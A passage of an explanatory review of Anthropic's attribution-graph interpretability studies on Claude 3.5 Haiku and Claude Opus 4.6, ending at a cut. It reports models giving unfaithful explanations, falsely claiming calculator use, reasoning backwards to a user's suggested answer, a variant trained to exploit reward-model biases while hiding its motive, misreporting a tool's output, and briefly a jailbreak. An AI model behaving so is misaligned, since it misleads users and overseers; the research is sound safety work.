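Haiku can also use a sum as an intermediate step. It completes the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with "27", so it has to add 4 and 5 without answering "9". In the graph, the features for 4+5 promote "9", but they also feed features that use 9 in the multiplication. Features for the type of expression favour the second route. Lindsey and colleagues think this may be a general way for the model to reuse one computation for different purposes, although they call the graph only suggestive.

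The addition study also shows how easily researchers can mislabel a feature. Before plotting the complete grids, Ameisen and colleagues concluded from text examples that a feature that detects 6+9 detected a sum ending in 5, because the number that followed usually did end in 5. They found the mistake only because they could check every pair of numbers. No such check exists for the features in the poem, so their labels are probably less exact.

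### How Haiku explains its own addition

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku to add 36 and 59, and then asked how it had got the answer. Haiku described the method taught in schools, saying it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. But the graph for "95" in that conversation contained the same input, lookup and sum features as the graph for the bare sum, so the researchers conclude that Haiku hadn't used that method.

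The description is partly right, since both methods rely on knowing that 6+9 ends in 5. But in the school method, the tens digit depends on the carried 1, so the last digits have to be added first. When the researchers suppressed the last-digit path in the experiments on the bare sum, the features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact, so this estimate doesn't seem to depend on a carry. The graph is incomplete and can't rule out a small contribution from carrying somewhere in the model, but it shows another method that accounts for the answer, and the interventions support that method.

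Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch comes from training. Haiku learned to explain arithmetic by imitating human explanations, which usually describe carrying. It learned to do arithmetic by getting better at predicting the answer, which didn't require carrying. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and their graph traces how Haiku produced "95", not how it produced the explanation.

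The study doesn't show how often such accounts are wrong. Other researchers have found the same problem in different settings, and *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) investigates whether training can make a model's explanations match what happens inside it.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues also tested whether Haiku uses a shared mechanism or separate ones to answer the same question in different languages. They compared three prompts with the same meaning. The English prompt is 'The opposite of "small" is "', the French one is 'Le contraire de "petit" est "', and the Chinese one asks for the opposite of "小". Haiku completes each with a word for "large" in the right language.

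The three graphs have much the same structure. Features that are active in many languages represent the idea of smallness and the request for an opposite, and they lead to features for largeness. The French word "contraire" is split into several tokens, which the early layers combine before activating the shared features for an opposite. In parallel, other features track the language. Some respond to an opening quotation mark in a particular language, others to the beginning of a document in that language. These language features combine with the features for largeness to promote "large", "grand" or "大".

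Of the 27 features in the groups that the researchers labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Pruning removes active features that have too little influence on the answer, so the prompts share more active features than the graphs can show to be involved in computing all three answers.

The researchers think of the task as an operation (finding the opposite), an operand (small) and a language. If these parts are separate in Haiku, it should be possible to change one and keep the other two. They tried this for each part.

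| Part changed | Features replaced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | "Antonym" by "synonym", in the middle layers at the last token | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | The size aspect of "small" by the heat aspect of "hot", in early layers at that word | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | The features that detect the prompt's language by those for another, in the first few layers at the last token | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

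The new features for the operation and the operand came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. This is the best evidence that the languages share a mechanism. If Haiku had a separate French circuit, features from an English prompt shouldn't produce correct French answers.

To swap the operation, the researchers had to inject the synonym features at six times their activation on the prompt they came from. The answer began to change at about four times the original activation. This threshold was fairly consistent across the three languages, as one would expect if all three use the same features. To swap the operand, the researchers picked the features with the most influence in the graph, since many features seem to be active simply on the words "small" and "hot".

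The graphs don't show how the request for an opposite turns "small" into "large". Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the antonym features do this by changing what attention heads attend to, which the graphs can't show because they hold attention patterns fixed. The researchers present the case as a concrete counterexample to their method. They guessed that Haiku has "opposite heads", attention heads that invert the meaning of what they copy.

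Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) returned to the French prompt in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, using a method that splits each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the attended position. They found that a limited set of attention heads connects "small" to "large". When they suppressed the "opposite" features at the attending position, Haiku became much less likely to answer "large" in French and began to predict "petit" or words close to it, such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing "adjective" features at the attended position had a similar but smaller effect. The experiment supports the guess that the request for an opposite works at least partly through attention.

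### How much do languages share beyond one question?

To test how general the sharing is beyond one question about antonyms, Lindsey and colleagues had Claude translate paragraphs on a wide range of topics into French and Chinese, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. For every pair of languages and every layer, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one. If a paragraph and its translation each activate 100 features at some layer and 40 of these are the same, the overlap is 40 out of 160, or 25%. They made the same calculation for unrelated paragraphs as a baseline, because some features are active on almost any text.

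The overlap in features between languages was low in the first and last layers, which deal with particular words, and higher in the middle. It was also higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and either English or French, which use a different script. According to Anthropic's summary, the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in the smaller model.

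The researchers take this as a sign that sharing increases with scale, but with only two models this remains a conjecture. Each model was also measured with a different transcoder, so some of the difference could come from how finely each transcoder divides up concepts. If a transcoder has one feature for "small" in English and another for "small" in French, the measured overlap will be too low even if the model treats the two words alike. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues consider the generalisation they find a lower bound.

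Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether language models work internally in English or in a representation not specific to any language, and Lindsey and colleagues found some support for both views. Haiku's middle layers use features that are active across languages, but the multilingual features for saying "large" often have stronger direct connections to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages. French and Chinese answers depend more than English ones on additional features for saying a particular word in a particular language.

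The English quotation-mark features are also consistent with this. Their direct effect on the features for saying "large" in English is weak and mixed. They more clearly suppress features that would otherwise suppress the English word and promote its equivalents in other languages. One of these suppressed features promotes words for "large" in French and other Romance languages. The English features therefore mainly stop other features from blocking an answer that the shared features already promote, while the features for other languages have to redirect that answer.

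Lindsey and colleagues conclude from the connections in the graphs that English is Haiku's default output language. The language swap shows that they can change the output language, but to test the default directly, they would need to remove the language features without replacing them and see whether Haiku answers in English. It is also unknown whether a model trained on a more even mix of languages would have such a default.

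## What did the graphs show about invented answers, refusals and misleading explanations?

Lindsey and colleagues inferred from their graphs that Claude 3.5 Haiku has another default besides English. When the model acts as an assistant, its default response to a question seems to be that it can't answer, unless something in the question switches this response off.

### Declining unless the name is familiar

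In pretraining, a model learns to continue text plausibly, whether or not it has the relevant facts. When the researchers gave Haiku the start of a sentence, "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", outside a conversation, it continued with "Pickleball" and a description of the game. The name gives no clue to the sport, but such a sentence nearly always ends with one, so naming a sport more or less at random is a reasonable prediction. Finetuning discourages this kind of guessing in conversations. When the researchers asked as a user which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said it couldn't find a record of a sports figure by that name.

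The graph for the start of the apology contains two competing paths. One runs from sports features to features that promote the name of a sport. The other, stronger path runs through a group of "can't answer" features, which are active in texts where an assistant questions the premise of a request or lacks the information to respond. They receive input directly from features that respond to almost any conversation between a human and an assistant, so the format alone pushes Haiku towards declining. They receive more input from a group of "unknown name" features. The tokens of "Michael Batkin" and a general feature for first names activate this second group, which suggests that Haiku treats any name as unfamiliar by default.

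When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Haiku answered "Basketball", and the "can't answer" features were either inactive or weaker than they were for Batkin. In this graph, features for Michael Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group.

The researchers tested this explanation by activating the "known answer" and "known entity" features on the Batkin question. As expected, Haiku gave a false answer, naming a seemingly random sport, and in some cases chess. When they instead suppressed the "known answer" features on the Jordan question, Haiku sometimes responded with words that suggest uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified", although it had the fact it needed.

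Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question wasn't enough to make Haiku decline, although the graph for Batkin shows these features promoting "can't answer". This suggests that a familiar name does more than remove the "unknown name" signal. As with other prompts, the interventions also had to be very strong, and the researchers again conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

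Earlier researchers had used sparse autoencoders to find features for known and unknown entities, and had shown that changing these features could cause refusals or false answers. The graphs also show where such features get their input and what they act on. They raise the question of whether Haiku has any information about its own knowledge. Lindsey and colleagues say it could simply be making a plausible guess about what it knows, based on the person or thing named in the question.

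### A famous name and the wrong paper

Such a guess can go wrong when Haiku recognises a name but lacks the particular fact. When the researchers asked it to name a paper by the deep learning researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous deep learning paper that Karpathy didn't write. When they asked about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study, Haiku replied that it couldn't confidently name a paper by him.

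The mechanism for Batson closely resembles the one for Batkin. Features for the assistant's role and two features that seem to represent unknown names promote "can't answer", and none of the "known answer" features found on the Jordan question are active. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features, Haiku invented an answer too, and the effect grew as they increased the activation.

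On the Karpathy question, several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features are active without any intervention, though more weakly than for Jordan. They suppress both "unknown name" and "can't answer". Weak activation can be enough because of how a feature's inputs add up. With invented numbers, suppose a "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 2:

| Name in the question | From the chat format | From "unknown name" | From "known" features | Total | Feature |
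|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | on |
| Very familiar | 3 | 0 | −6 | −3 | off |
| Fairly familiar | 3 | 0.5 | −2 | 1.5 | off |

In the last row, the "known" features have only a third of their full effect for this name, but the total still falls below the threshold. This sum does not depend on whether the model can produce the fact the user asked for. Once Haiku has begun to answer, a well-known paper from Karpathy's field is a plausible guess.

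When the researchers strongly suppressed the "known" features on the Karpathy question, the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features became more active, and Haiku eventually declined to answer. This shows that the false answer depended on the "known" features. Suppressing them may not be a good remedy for false answers in general, though, because the same kind of intervention made Haiku hesitate about Michael Jordan's sport, which it could otherwise name. The features that determine whether Haiku answers seem to be partly separate from those that find the answer. The researchers leave open how the two sets become mismatched and whether other mechanisms serve to detect the mistake.

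### Many kinds of harm, one general group

Haiku also declines requests it could answer, because finetuning taught it to refuse harmful ones. Some refusals require an inference. Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with either bleach or ammonia, but it refuses to write one for cleaning with both, since the mixture gives off toxic gas. Its refusals usually begin with "I", so Lindsey and colleagues traced the graph back from that word to study the decision to refuse.

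To look beyond single prompts, the researchers estimated how strongly features influence one another in general. They started from a feature for harmful requests and followed its strongest connections backwards, which often led to features for specific harms or categories of harm. These features aren't limited to conversations with an assistant. Following the connections forwards led to refusal features in later layers.

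They then checked this pattern on 200 varied harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public dataset. They computed an attribution graph for each prompt and ranked the features by their average influence across the graphs. Several dozen features were consistently influential where Haiku refused, and these features also had strong general connections to one another. The researchers describe two main categories:

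- Features for a particular harmful or dangerous concept, such as backdoors in the context of hacking, are mostly active on the kind of text used in pretraining.
- Features for harmful requests in general respond to many kinds of harm, typically when a human asks an assistant for something inappropriate. They get positive input from the features for particular harms.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learns about separate harms in pretraining, and that finetuning then connects them to a general group that triggers refusals. As further evidence, they report that transcoders trained only on pretraining data had very few refusal features. But transcoders learn features from their training text, and pretraining text contains few refusals by an assistant, so these transcoders could miss refusal features regardless of when Haiku acquired them. The two categories fit the hypothesis, but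 a direct test would compare the same connections before and after finetuning.

When the researchers compared the decoder vectors of the influential features in the general group, they found several loose clusters with different meanings. Earlier work had found a single direction in a model's activations that controls whether it refuses. The interventions on Haiku are consistent with such a direction, but Lindsey and colleagues suspect that it represents harm in general more than the act of refusing. They add that Haiku may have stronger safety training than the models in the earlier work, so that a researcher has to intervene at an earlier step to prevent a refusal. It is still unclear how many reasons for refusing remain distinct at this stage.

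One study examined a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. Haiku began to comply before combining the parts of the request into a representation of the harmful request as a whole. However, the graph couldn't directly show why the refusal features stayed inactive.

### A diagnosis that isn't in the prompt

A medical example shows an intermediate step that the prompt never mentions. The researchers described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes, and had Haiku name one other symptom to ask about. Its most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. In the graph, the patient's details activate preeclampsia features, which promote both answers. The pregnancy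 contributes most to these features, followed by the blood pressure. Weaker competing features represent disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, a common symptom of those disorders. This supports the graph, because the new answer fits an alternative diagnosis that was already in it. Lindsey and colleagues warn that one brief case with textbook symptoms doesn't justify trusting a model's medical answers without a human expert.

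Other cases were less clear. For a man with gradually worsening breathlessness and swollen ankles, Haiku suggested asking about chest pain. His symptoms fed into features for heart failure. Features for an acute blockage of blood to the heart also promoted "chest", but received only weak input from his symptoms. Asking about chest pain is a good way to distinguish between the two conditions, but the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether Haiku had suggested it for that reason. They also found that the model often uses many rules of thumb in parallel, some less medically sound than others.

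### When the written steps aren't the real ones

Haiku followed its answer about chest pain with a list of medical reasons. Such explanations are easier to read than a graph, but they can be wrong. Haiku wrote that it had carried a 1 when adding 36 and 59, but it had not. Models also write out steps before answering (chain-of-thought reasoning), and users may take these steps for a record of how the model reached its answer.

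Lindsey and colleagues compared three problems that Haiku solved in writing. For each problem, they computed a graph for an intermediate result to see what that number depended on.

| Number needed | What Haiku wrote | What the graph shows |
|---|---|---|
| The square root of 0.64 | A calculation with the right result | The square root of 64, which is 8 |
| The cosine of 23,423 | A result, supposedly from a calculator | No sign of a calculation |
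| The cosine of 23,423, with a final answer of 4 suggested by the user | A calculation with the result 0.8 | 4 divided by 5, which is 0.8 |

In the first case, the written step matches the computation in the graph. In the second, Haiku had no calculator, so its claim to have used one was false whatever happened inside the model. The researchers call this bullshitting in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, making up an answer without regard for the truth. The graph shows no calculation, but it is incomplete, so Haiku may still have done one. For instance, it might favour digits that are common in cosines, which lie close to 1 or −1 more often than near 0.

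The third case is harder to detect from the text. The user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku had to find the cosine of 23,423 radians and multiply it by 5, so the cosine would have to be 0.8 for the user's answer to be right. In the graph, features for the user's "4" combine with features for "5" and for dividing by 5. Together they activate a feature for 4 divided by 5, which promotes 8 as the next digit. Haiku therefore worked backwards from the suggested answer and presented the result as a step towards it. Checking the number might not reveal this, because the cosine is about 0.76 and 0.8 could pass for a rough calculation.

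When the researchers suppressed each group of features on this route, the later groups became less active. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or dividing by 5 moved Haiku's result away from 0.8, and suppressing the last two steps made an 8 less likely.

The researchers also changed the suggested answer. In the cosine problem, Haiku's written reasoning consistently ended at whatever answer the user suggested. In the square-root problem, Haiku always found that the square root of 64 is 8 and reached the correct answer, despite some second-guessing. This is strong evidence, without relying on a transcoder, that only the cosine answer depended on the hint.

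Researchers had used similar tests before, changing a hint and checking whether the answer changed without the written reasoning mentioning the hint. The graph also shows the route from the hint to the answer, including the division by 5, from a single run of the model. That could help when an auditor doesn't know which part of a prompt to vary. These prompts don't test this use, because Lindsey and colleagues already had a clear guess about what they would find. The examples are also somewhat artificial, and the graphs don't explain why Haiku used the hint. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that features for flattering the user or for using hints affect where the model attends, which their method doesn't trace.

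### A hidden goal that the researchers already knew

The next study concerns a variant of Haiku with a reason to give misleading explanations. Marks and colleagues had earlier trained it to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. They first trained it on invented documents about an Oxford study that listed such biases. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. They then finetuned the model to act on some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them, so it did not reveal its motive when asked.

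The model also began to act on biases that it had read about in the documents but never practised, and even on new ones described in a prompt. This suggests that it had learned a general strategy of pleasing reward models as well as particular habits. Lindsey and colleagues already knew this when they began using attribution graphs to find out how the goal affected the model's responses.

The researchers trained a new CLT with 10 million features on pretraining data, including the invented documents but no conversations with an assistant. One feature was active almost only on passages about the Oxford study or its list of biases. When the researchers presented 100 short questions and statements as messages to an assistant, the feature was active on all 100. Without the conversation format, it was active on only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. One of the listed biases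 concerns poems. The researchers found five more features that seemed related to the biases. Each was active in 19% to 100% of the conversations, but in at most 3% of the same texts without the format.

The graphs connect these features to the model's behaviour. In three examples, the bias features were part of the graph for a biased response, and suppressing them changed the output:

| Request | Biased response | With the bias features suppressed |
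|---|---|---|
| A one-line poem | An added verse about writing the poem | Probability of such a verse falls from about 48% to 12% |
| The top law schools | Advice to call the emergency number 911, or to vote | Advice to call falls from 42% to 6% of 50 responses, advice to vote from 56% to 0% |
| The best ingredient for a soup | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

In the first two graphs, the bias features get their input mainly from features for conversations with an assistant. The bias features combine with features for the topic of the request, such as poetry or law, to promote the unrequested addition. The model had never been trained to add verses about its poems or tell people to call 911, so the graphs support the idea that one general mechanism produces several biases.

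In the soup example, by contrast, finetuning had directly trained the model to recommend chocolate. The path from the bias features to "Chocolate" is fairly weak, and ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs, promote that answer directly and more strongly. In addition to the general strategy, finetuning therefore seems to have created a habit of recommending chocolate. An auditor who saw only the response couldn't tell the two apart. The general strategy still mattered, since suppressing the bias features was enough to change the answer.

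The researchers already knew about the goal, so these results don't show that the graphs would have uncovered it otherwise. They could recognise the first feature because the training data described the biases explicitly and they knew which documents to look for. The texts that most strongly activated the other five features were harder to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues ask whether their method could find subtler goals that no particular document describes.

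The graphs suggest one way to audit a model without knowing its goal. An auditor could list the features that become active whenever the model acts as an assistant, whatever the topic, and examine any that have no obvious reason to be there. For example, a feature for biased reward models would stand out if it were active during an ordinary question about law schools.

The researchers also caution against relying on the method for safety audits because they see "a very significant likelihood" that it would miss the computation that matters. If an audit with these tools found nothing wrong, they would treat that as only very modest evidence that a model is safe. A graph that shows an unwanted mechanism, confirmed by interventions, is still useful even if graphs often miss such mechanisms.

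### Explaining odd behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic has since used attribution graphs in a safety assessment of at least one later model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's February report on its abilities and safety, describes graphs for two unwanted behaviours. The graphs came from a weakly causal crosscoder, a related kind of sparse network, instead of a CLT.

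The first behaviour was misreporting a tool's output. In one test, Anthropic's researchers gave Opus 4.6 a maths problem and a tool that returned 492, although the correct answer was 491. The model reported that the tool had returned 491. When the researchers first looked at its internal activity, they found features related to bugs and deception, so they investigated whether it was deliberately lying.

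The graph suggested a more benign cause. Opus 4.6 had already computed the answer while reading the problem, before it called the tool, and a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active at that point. When it reported the result, attention brought in information from both the tool's output, which promoted 492, and the earlier computation, which promoted 491 more strongly. Anthropic concludes that this competition, rather than an intention to deceive, put the corrected number into the response.

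That conclusion applies better to the model's choice of number than to its false claim about the tool. After the model had written 491, features for deception and for mistakes did become active. The researchers also used an activation oracle, a version of the model finetuned to describe internal activations in words. For the token after 491, the oracle produced the description "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it wrote doubts such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" They take these results as evidence that the model represents its report as misleading after making it, but not that this representation caused the report.

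The order of events supports this reading, since a feature that becomes active only after 491 can't have caused that token. But a graph can miss causes, and the evidence for this case doesn't include an intervention on the feature for numbers ending in 91, so the explanation is less well tested than the one for Dallas and Austin.

The second behaviour, which Anthropic calls "answer thrashing", appeared during training. On a geometry problem, the model repeatedly calculated the correct area, 24, but wrote 48, noted the mistake and wrote 48 again. Its reasoning became agitated, at one point blaming a demon, and it gave 48 as its final answer. The training data wrongly listed 48 as the answer, so the model had received higher rewards for it.

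The researchers traced back from "48" and found a "say 48" feature already active on the problem statement. They also applied an activation oracle to a token there, and its output also described 48 as the standard answer to a classic problem. Both results support the explanation that the model had memorised the wrong answer and that this answer competed with its calculation. The faulty training label is independent evidence for this, so this finding is the more secure of the two. Anthropic did not see such distressed reasoning in ordinary pilot use and doesn't expect it to be common outside training.

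In both cases, the researchers had already noticed something odd in a transcript and used a graph to explain it. To search for problems, they monitored a fraction of the training transcripts for SAE features representing concepts such as deception, distress and being tested. They also looked for the features whose activity had changed most during finetuning, as they had done for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both released in 2025. This comparison doesn't require an attribution graph. For Sonnet 4.5, it had revealed a large increase in the activity of features related to being tested.

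## Why did most prompts give no satisfying explanation?

Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", though they say the share is difficult to quantify precisely. They chose the published cases from these successes, so nearly every graph described so far led to an explanation that the researchers could put into words and test. Even in those cases, they say, the explanations cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

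### What "about a quarter" means

The figure is the researchers' own estimate. They don't say how many prompts they tried, how they picked them, or what counted as "satisfying", and they don't report that anyone else judged the same graphs independently. The number of prompts greatly affects how precise the estimate is. If 10 graphs out of a random sample of 40 had been satisfying, the true rate could plausibly be from about 14% to 40%. With 100 out of 400, the range would shrink to roughly 21% to 29%.

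The rate also may not hold for ordinary use of the model. The researchers presumably tried prompts on which they hoped to find something, and most of the published ones are short, so the method could well do worse on long conversations. A satisfying explanation can also be wrong, especially about effects many layers later, because the replacement model's errors compound.

Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as existence proofs, concrete evidence that a particular mechanism operates in a particular context. In the Dallas prompt, for example, swapping "Texas" for "California" changed the answer to "Sacramento", which shows that Haiku can identify a state as an intermediate step to naming its capital. This one case refutes the claim that language models never do this, but hand-picked cases can't show how often Haiku does it, however many there are. The researchers say they can't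 guarantee that similar mechanisms operate beyond their examples, which they call "undoubtedly a biased sample" shaped by the limits of their tools.

The researchers tried to run the interventions only after settling on a case study. This makes it less likely that they picked cases because the interventions worked, but it doesn't make the cases any more typical.

Lindsey and colleagues argue that qualitative investigations are still the best way to judge the method, just as people judge a microscope by the discoveries it makes possible. This seems right for research, where someone who learns nothing from three prompts can try a fourth. It is less reassuring for an auditor, who may need an explanation of one particular worrying transcript.

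The researchers give several causes for the failures, but they don't say how many prompts failed for each.

### Copying a name and choosing a date

One cause is that the graphs take attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues report many prompts for which this makes the graphs "essentially useless" and publish two of them.

One example is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". In the graph, features for the earlier "Sally" connect directly to features for saying "Sally" and to the output. This shows that the model said "Sally" because the name appeared earlier, which is obvious from the prompt, but not how it found the right token. Earlier researchers had explained that step in very small models, where "induction heads" look for a token that was preceded by the current word. Here, the head attends to "Sally"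 because "Aunt" came before it. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method might even be seen as a regression in this case.

The other prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Haiku answers "B". The graph attributes this answer to a feature that is active on tokens following "(B)", and contains nothing about how Haiku identified 1945 as correct. The researchers investigated further and found three features that seem to be active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features were crucial to the answer, but the researchers could only conjecture how they affected attention.

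Ameisen and colleagues deliberately chose case studies in which attention wasn't central. The published findings therefore contain relatively little about how Haiku looks up, compares or keeps track of things in its prompt, although these may be among the most common things it does.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues returned to both prompts in July 2025. Their method starts from the score that a head computes for a pair of positions, before the scores are turned into attention weights. Let x_q be the residual stream at the position that attends and x_k the stream at the position it might attend to. Then

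score = x_q · W_QK x_k

where W_QK is a table of learned weights that combines the head's query and key transformations. SAEs trained on the residual stream split each of the two vectors into features, a constant offset and an error. Multiplying everything out gives

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j (v_i · W_QK v_j) + terms with an offset or an error

Here a_i and v_i are the activation and decoder vector of feature i at the attending position, and a_j and v_j are those of feature j at the other position. The score becomes a sum of contributions from feature pairs, and the researchers can rank these contributions by size.

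Suppose the final "Aunt" has a feature for expecting a name, with an activation of 2. "Sally" has a feature for first names, with an activation of 3, and one for names of aunts and uncles, with an activation of 2. If the "Aunt" feature has a weight of 0.5 with the first "Sally" feature and 1.5 with the second, the two pairs contribute 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 and 2 × 2 × 1.5 = 6. The score is their sum, 9, and two thirds of it comes from the second pair.

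The head divides its attention among positions in proportion to e raised to the power of each position's score, so the attention to one position also depends on the scores of the others. If the only competing token has a score of 8, "Sally" gets 73% of the attention. Without the feature for aunts and uncles, the score for "Sally" drops to 3 and its share to less than 1%. If the competing token's score were 1, the same drop would still leave "Sally" with 88%. Kamath and colleagues can compute the contributions at every position, but they have no automatic way to pick out which competing scores mattered.

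They also need to know which heads are responsible for an edge in the graph. With transcoders this is hard, because information can pass through a chain of heads on its way from one feature to another, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers in between. Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by using SAE features at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. A head's contribution to an edge from feature s to feature t is then

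a_s · a_t · (v_t · O_hV_h v_s) × (attention weight of head h)

where O_hV_h is the transformation that head h applies to what it copies. The price is that edges passing through MLP layers are no longer linear, which was the reason for using transcoders in the first place. Such an edge may be uninterpretable, or may hold only for the prompt at hand. The researchers also tried two designs that kept the transcoders, but errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

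### What the attention graphs recovered

For the Aunt Sally prompt, the new graphs fill in both steps. First, a group of heads at "Sally" attends to the preceding title and copies over the information that the previous token was "Aunt". Features for first names at "Sally" and for titles at "Aunt" account for most of these heads' scores. Later, another small group of heads at the final "Aunt" attends back to "Sally". These heads seem to combine two rules of thumb, attending to any name and attending to the name of an aunt or uncle.

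To test this, the researchers changed the features for names of aunts and uncles at "Sally", but only where the relevant heads compute their attention. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to do this in roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. This suggests that other heads normally compensate when some stop attending, which may help explain why so many interventions in the original papers had to be strong.

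For the question about 1945, the graphs support much of the earlier guess. A fairly small group of heads tends to attend to correct answers, and does so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to option A or C, and they regard the results as validating the mechanism. They then tried to trace the inputs to these features. Features for the end of World War II and for 1945 as the year it ended both seem to contribute, but error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens. The graph now shows how Haiku uses the "correct answer" features, but little of how it identifies 1945 as correct.

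The researchers also found an unexpected mechanism when they asked Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and to the same question with "red". They thought Haiku would work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence that it did. In the two graphs, largely the same kinds of features at "banana" lead to "Yes" in one case and "No" in the other.

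The difference lies in which attention heads carry the information. What the researchers call concordance heads attend to "banana" when the stated colour fits, and discordance heads attend to it when the colour doesn't fit. Pairing "yellow" with "banana" raises the concordance heads' scores and lowers the discordance heads' scores, while "red" does the opposite. When the researchers replaced "yellow" with "red" only in the input to these heads' attention, Haiku's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The original graphs add up the contributions of all heads and treat their attention as fixed, so they would not have shown this difference.

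The same heads seem to help check sums. Haiku answers yes when asked whether 18+5=23 and no when asked whether 18+6=23. Again, the researchers found no clear sign that Haiku computes the sum first. Features for numbers separated by 5 interact with the second number, and the two groups of heads respond to whether that number fits.

Kamath and colleagues call the new method a significant qualitative improvement and describe these cases as first attempts. They leave some questions open, such as how position affects attention when a prompt mentions several aunts. They also don't say what share of prompts they can now explain, so readers can't compare it with the original figure of a quarter.

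The group OpenMOSS has tried a different way to include attention in the graphs, according to Neuronpedia. Its "complete replacement models" replace attention with sparse, interpretable units and the MLP layers with transcoders. Neuronpedia can now generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model.

### Errors, and features that stay off

Error nodes can also hide nearly all the computation on a prompt. Ameisen and colleagues scrambled and oddly capitalised the letters in a request for malware, and Haiku refused it. The graph contains refusal features at the start of the assistant's turn, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens are errors, so the researchers couldn't find out what had triggered the refusal.

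They don't find this surprising, since the CLT had probably seen little text of this kind in training. The CLT's reconstruction error is an average, and it can evidently be much higher on unusual text. This is a particular problem for safety research, because people who try to get around a model's safeguards often write strange text on purpose. Larger CLTs would help somewhat, since part of the problem is that the CLT doesn't have a feature for every concept the model may know. But researchers who have since applied the method to smaller models still have this problem. In the Neuronpedia overview, Lindsey and colleagues write that in many cases there are too many error nodes to trace the important circuits.

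Even with no errors, a graph would leave out inactive features. This matters when the model's behavior depends on a feature staying inactive. For example, when Haiku invents a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the "known answer" features keep the "can't answer" features off. A graph of the invented answer has no nodes for the "can't answer" features, so it can't have edges showing that they were suppressed.

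The researchers can add inactive features to a graph by hand if they already suspect which ones matter. Otherwise they would have to search through millions. They narrowed the search by comparing pairs of prompts, such as the questions about Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin, and looking at features active on at least one. The "can't answer" features are clearly active for Batkin, so they may be what is missing from Jordan's graph.

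Ameisen and colleagues expect to need such pairs for many analyses. However, choosing the second prompt requires some idea of what the model might have done instead. This weakens the method's main attraction, that a researcher can explore a graph without starting from a hypothesis. As an alternative, they suggest switching off active features one at a time and recording which inactive ones turn on. This might work for features that a single other feature suppresses, but could miss those that several suppress together.

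### Twelve prompts that end in "during"

Some graphs are hard to use because their features are too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a general "say during" feature that was active on all twelve. They found that each feature was active on only some of the prompts, and that the features became less general as the CLT got larger.

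This is called feature splitting. Each of the narrower features might still represent something sensible, such as one kind of context in which "during" comes next. But a researcher who wants to know how Haiku decides to say "during" has to deal with a different set of features on each prompt. In a related problem, feature absorption, a specific feature replaces a general one in some cases, and the general one is no longer active in those cases. For example, a feature for US cities might be active for all of them except New York and Los Angeles. On a prompt about New York, a researcher could then wrongly conclude that the model wasn't representing a US city.

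Smaller CLTs have more general features but capture less of what the model does. The researchers instead group related features by hand, which takes a lot of work and probably loses information. For example, one of the features in the Dallas graph responds to law and government in Texas, which is irrelevant to naming the capital but could matter on another prompt. Grouping by hand also makes it hard to test whether a mechanism is general, because if two prompts activate different "Texas" features, someone has to decide whether they count as the same step.

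In the addition study, the researchers found several layers of specialised features that build on one another, which suggests that these groups may hide a lot of detail. They suspect that broad labels such as "unknown entity" or "harmful request" cover similarly intricate structures that they can't yet see. Other researchers have proposed SAEs with features at several levels of generality, and Ameisen and colleagues think transcoders probably need something similar.

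### Many features for one curve

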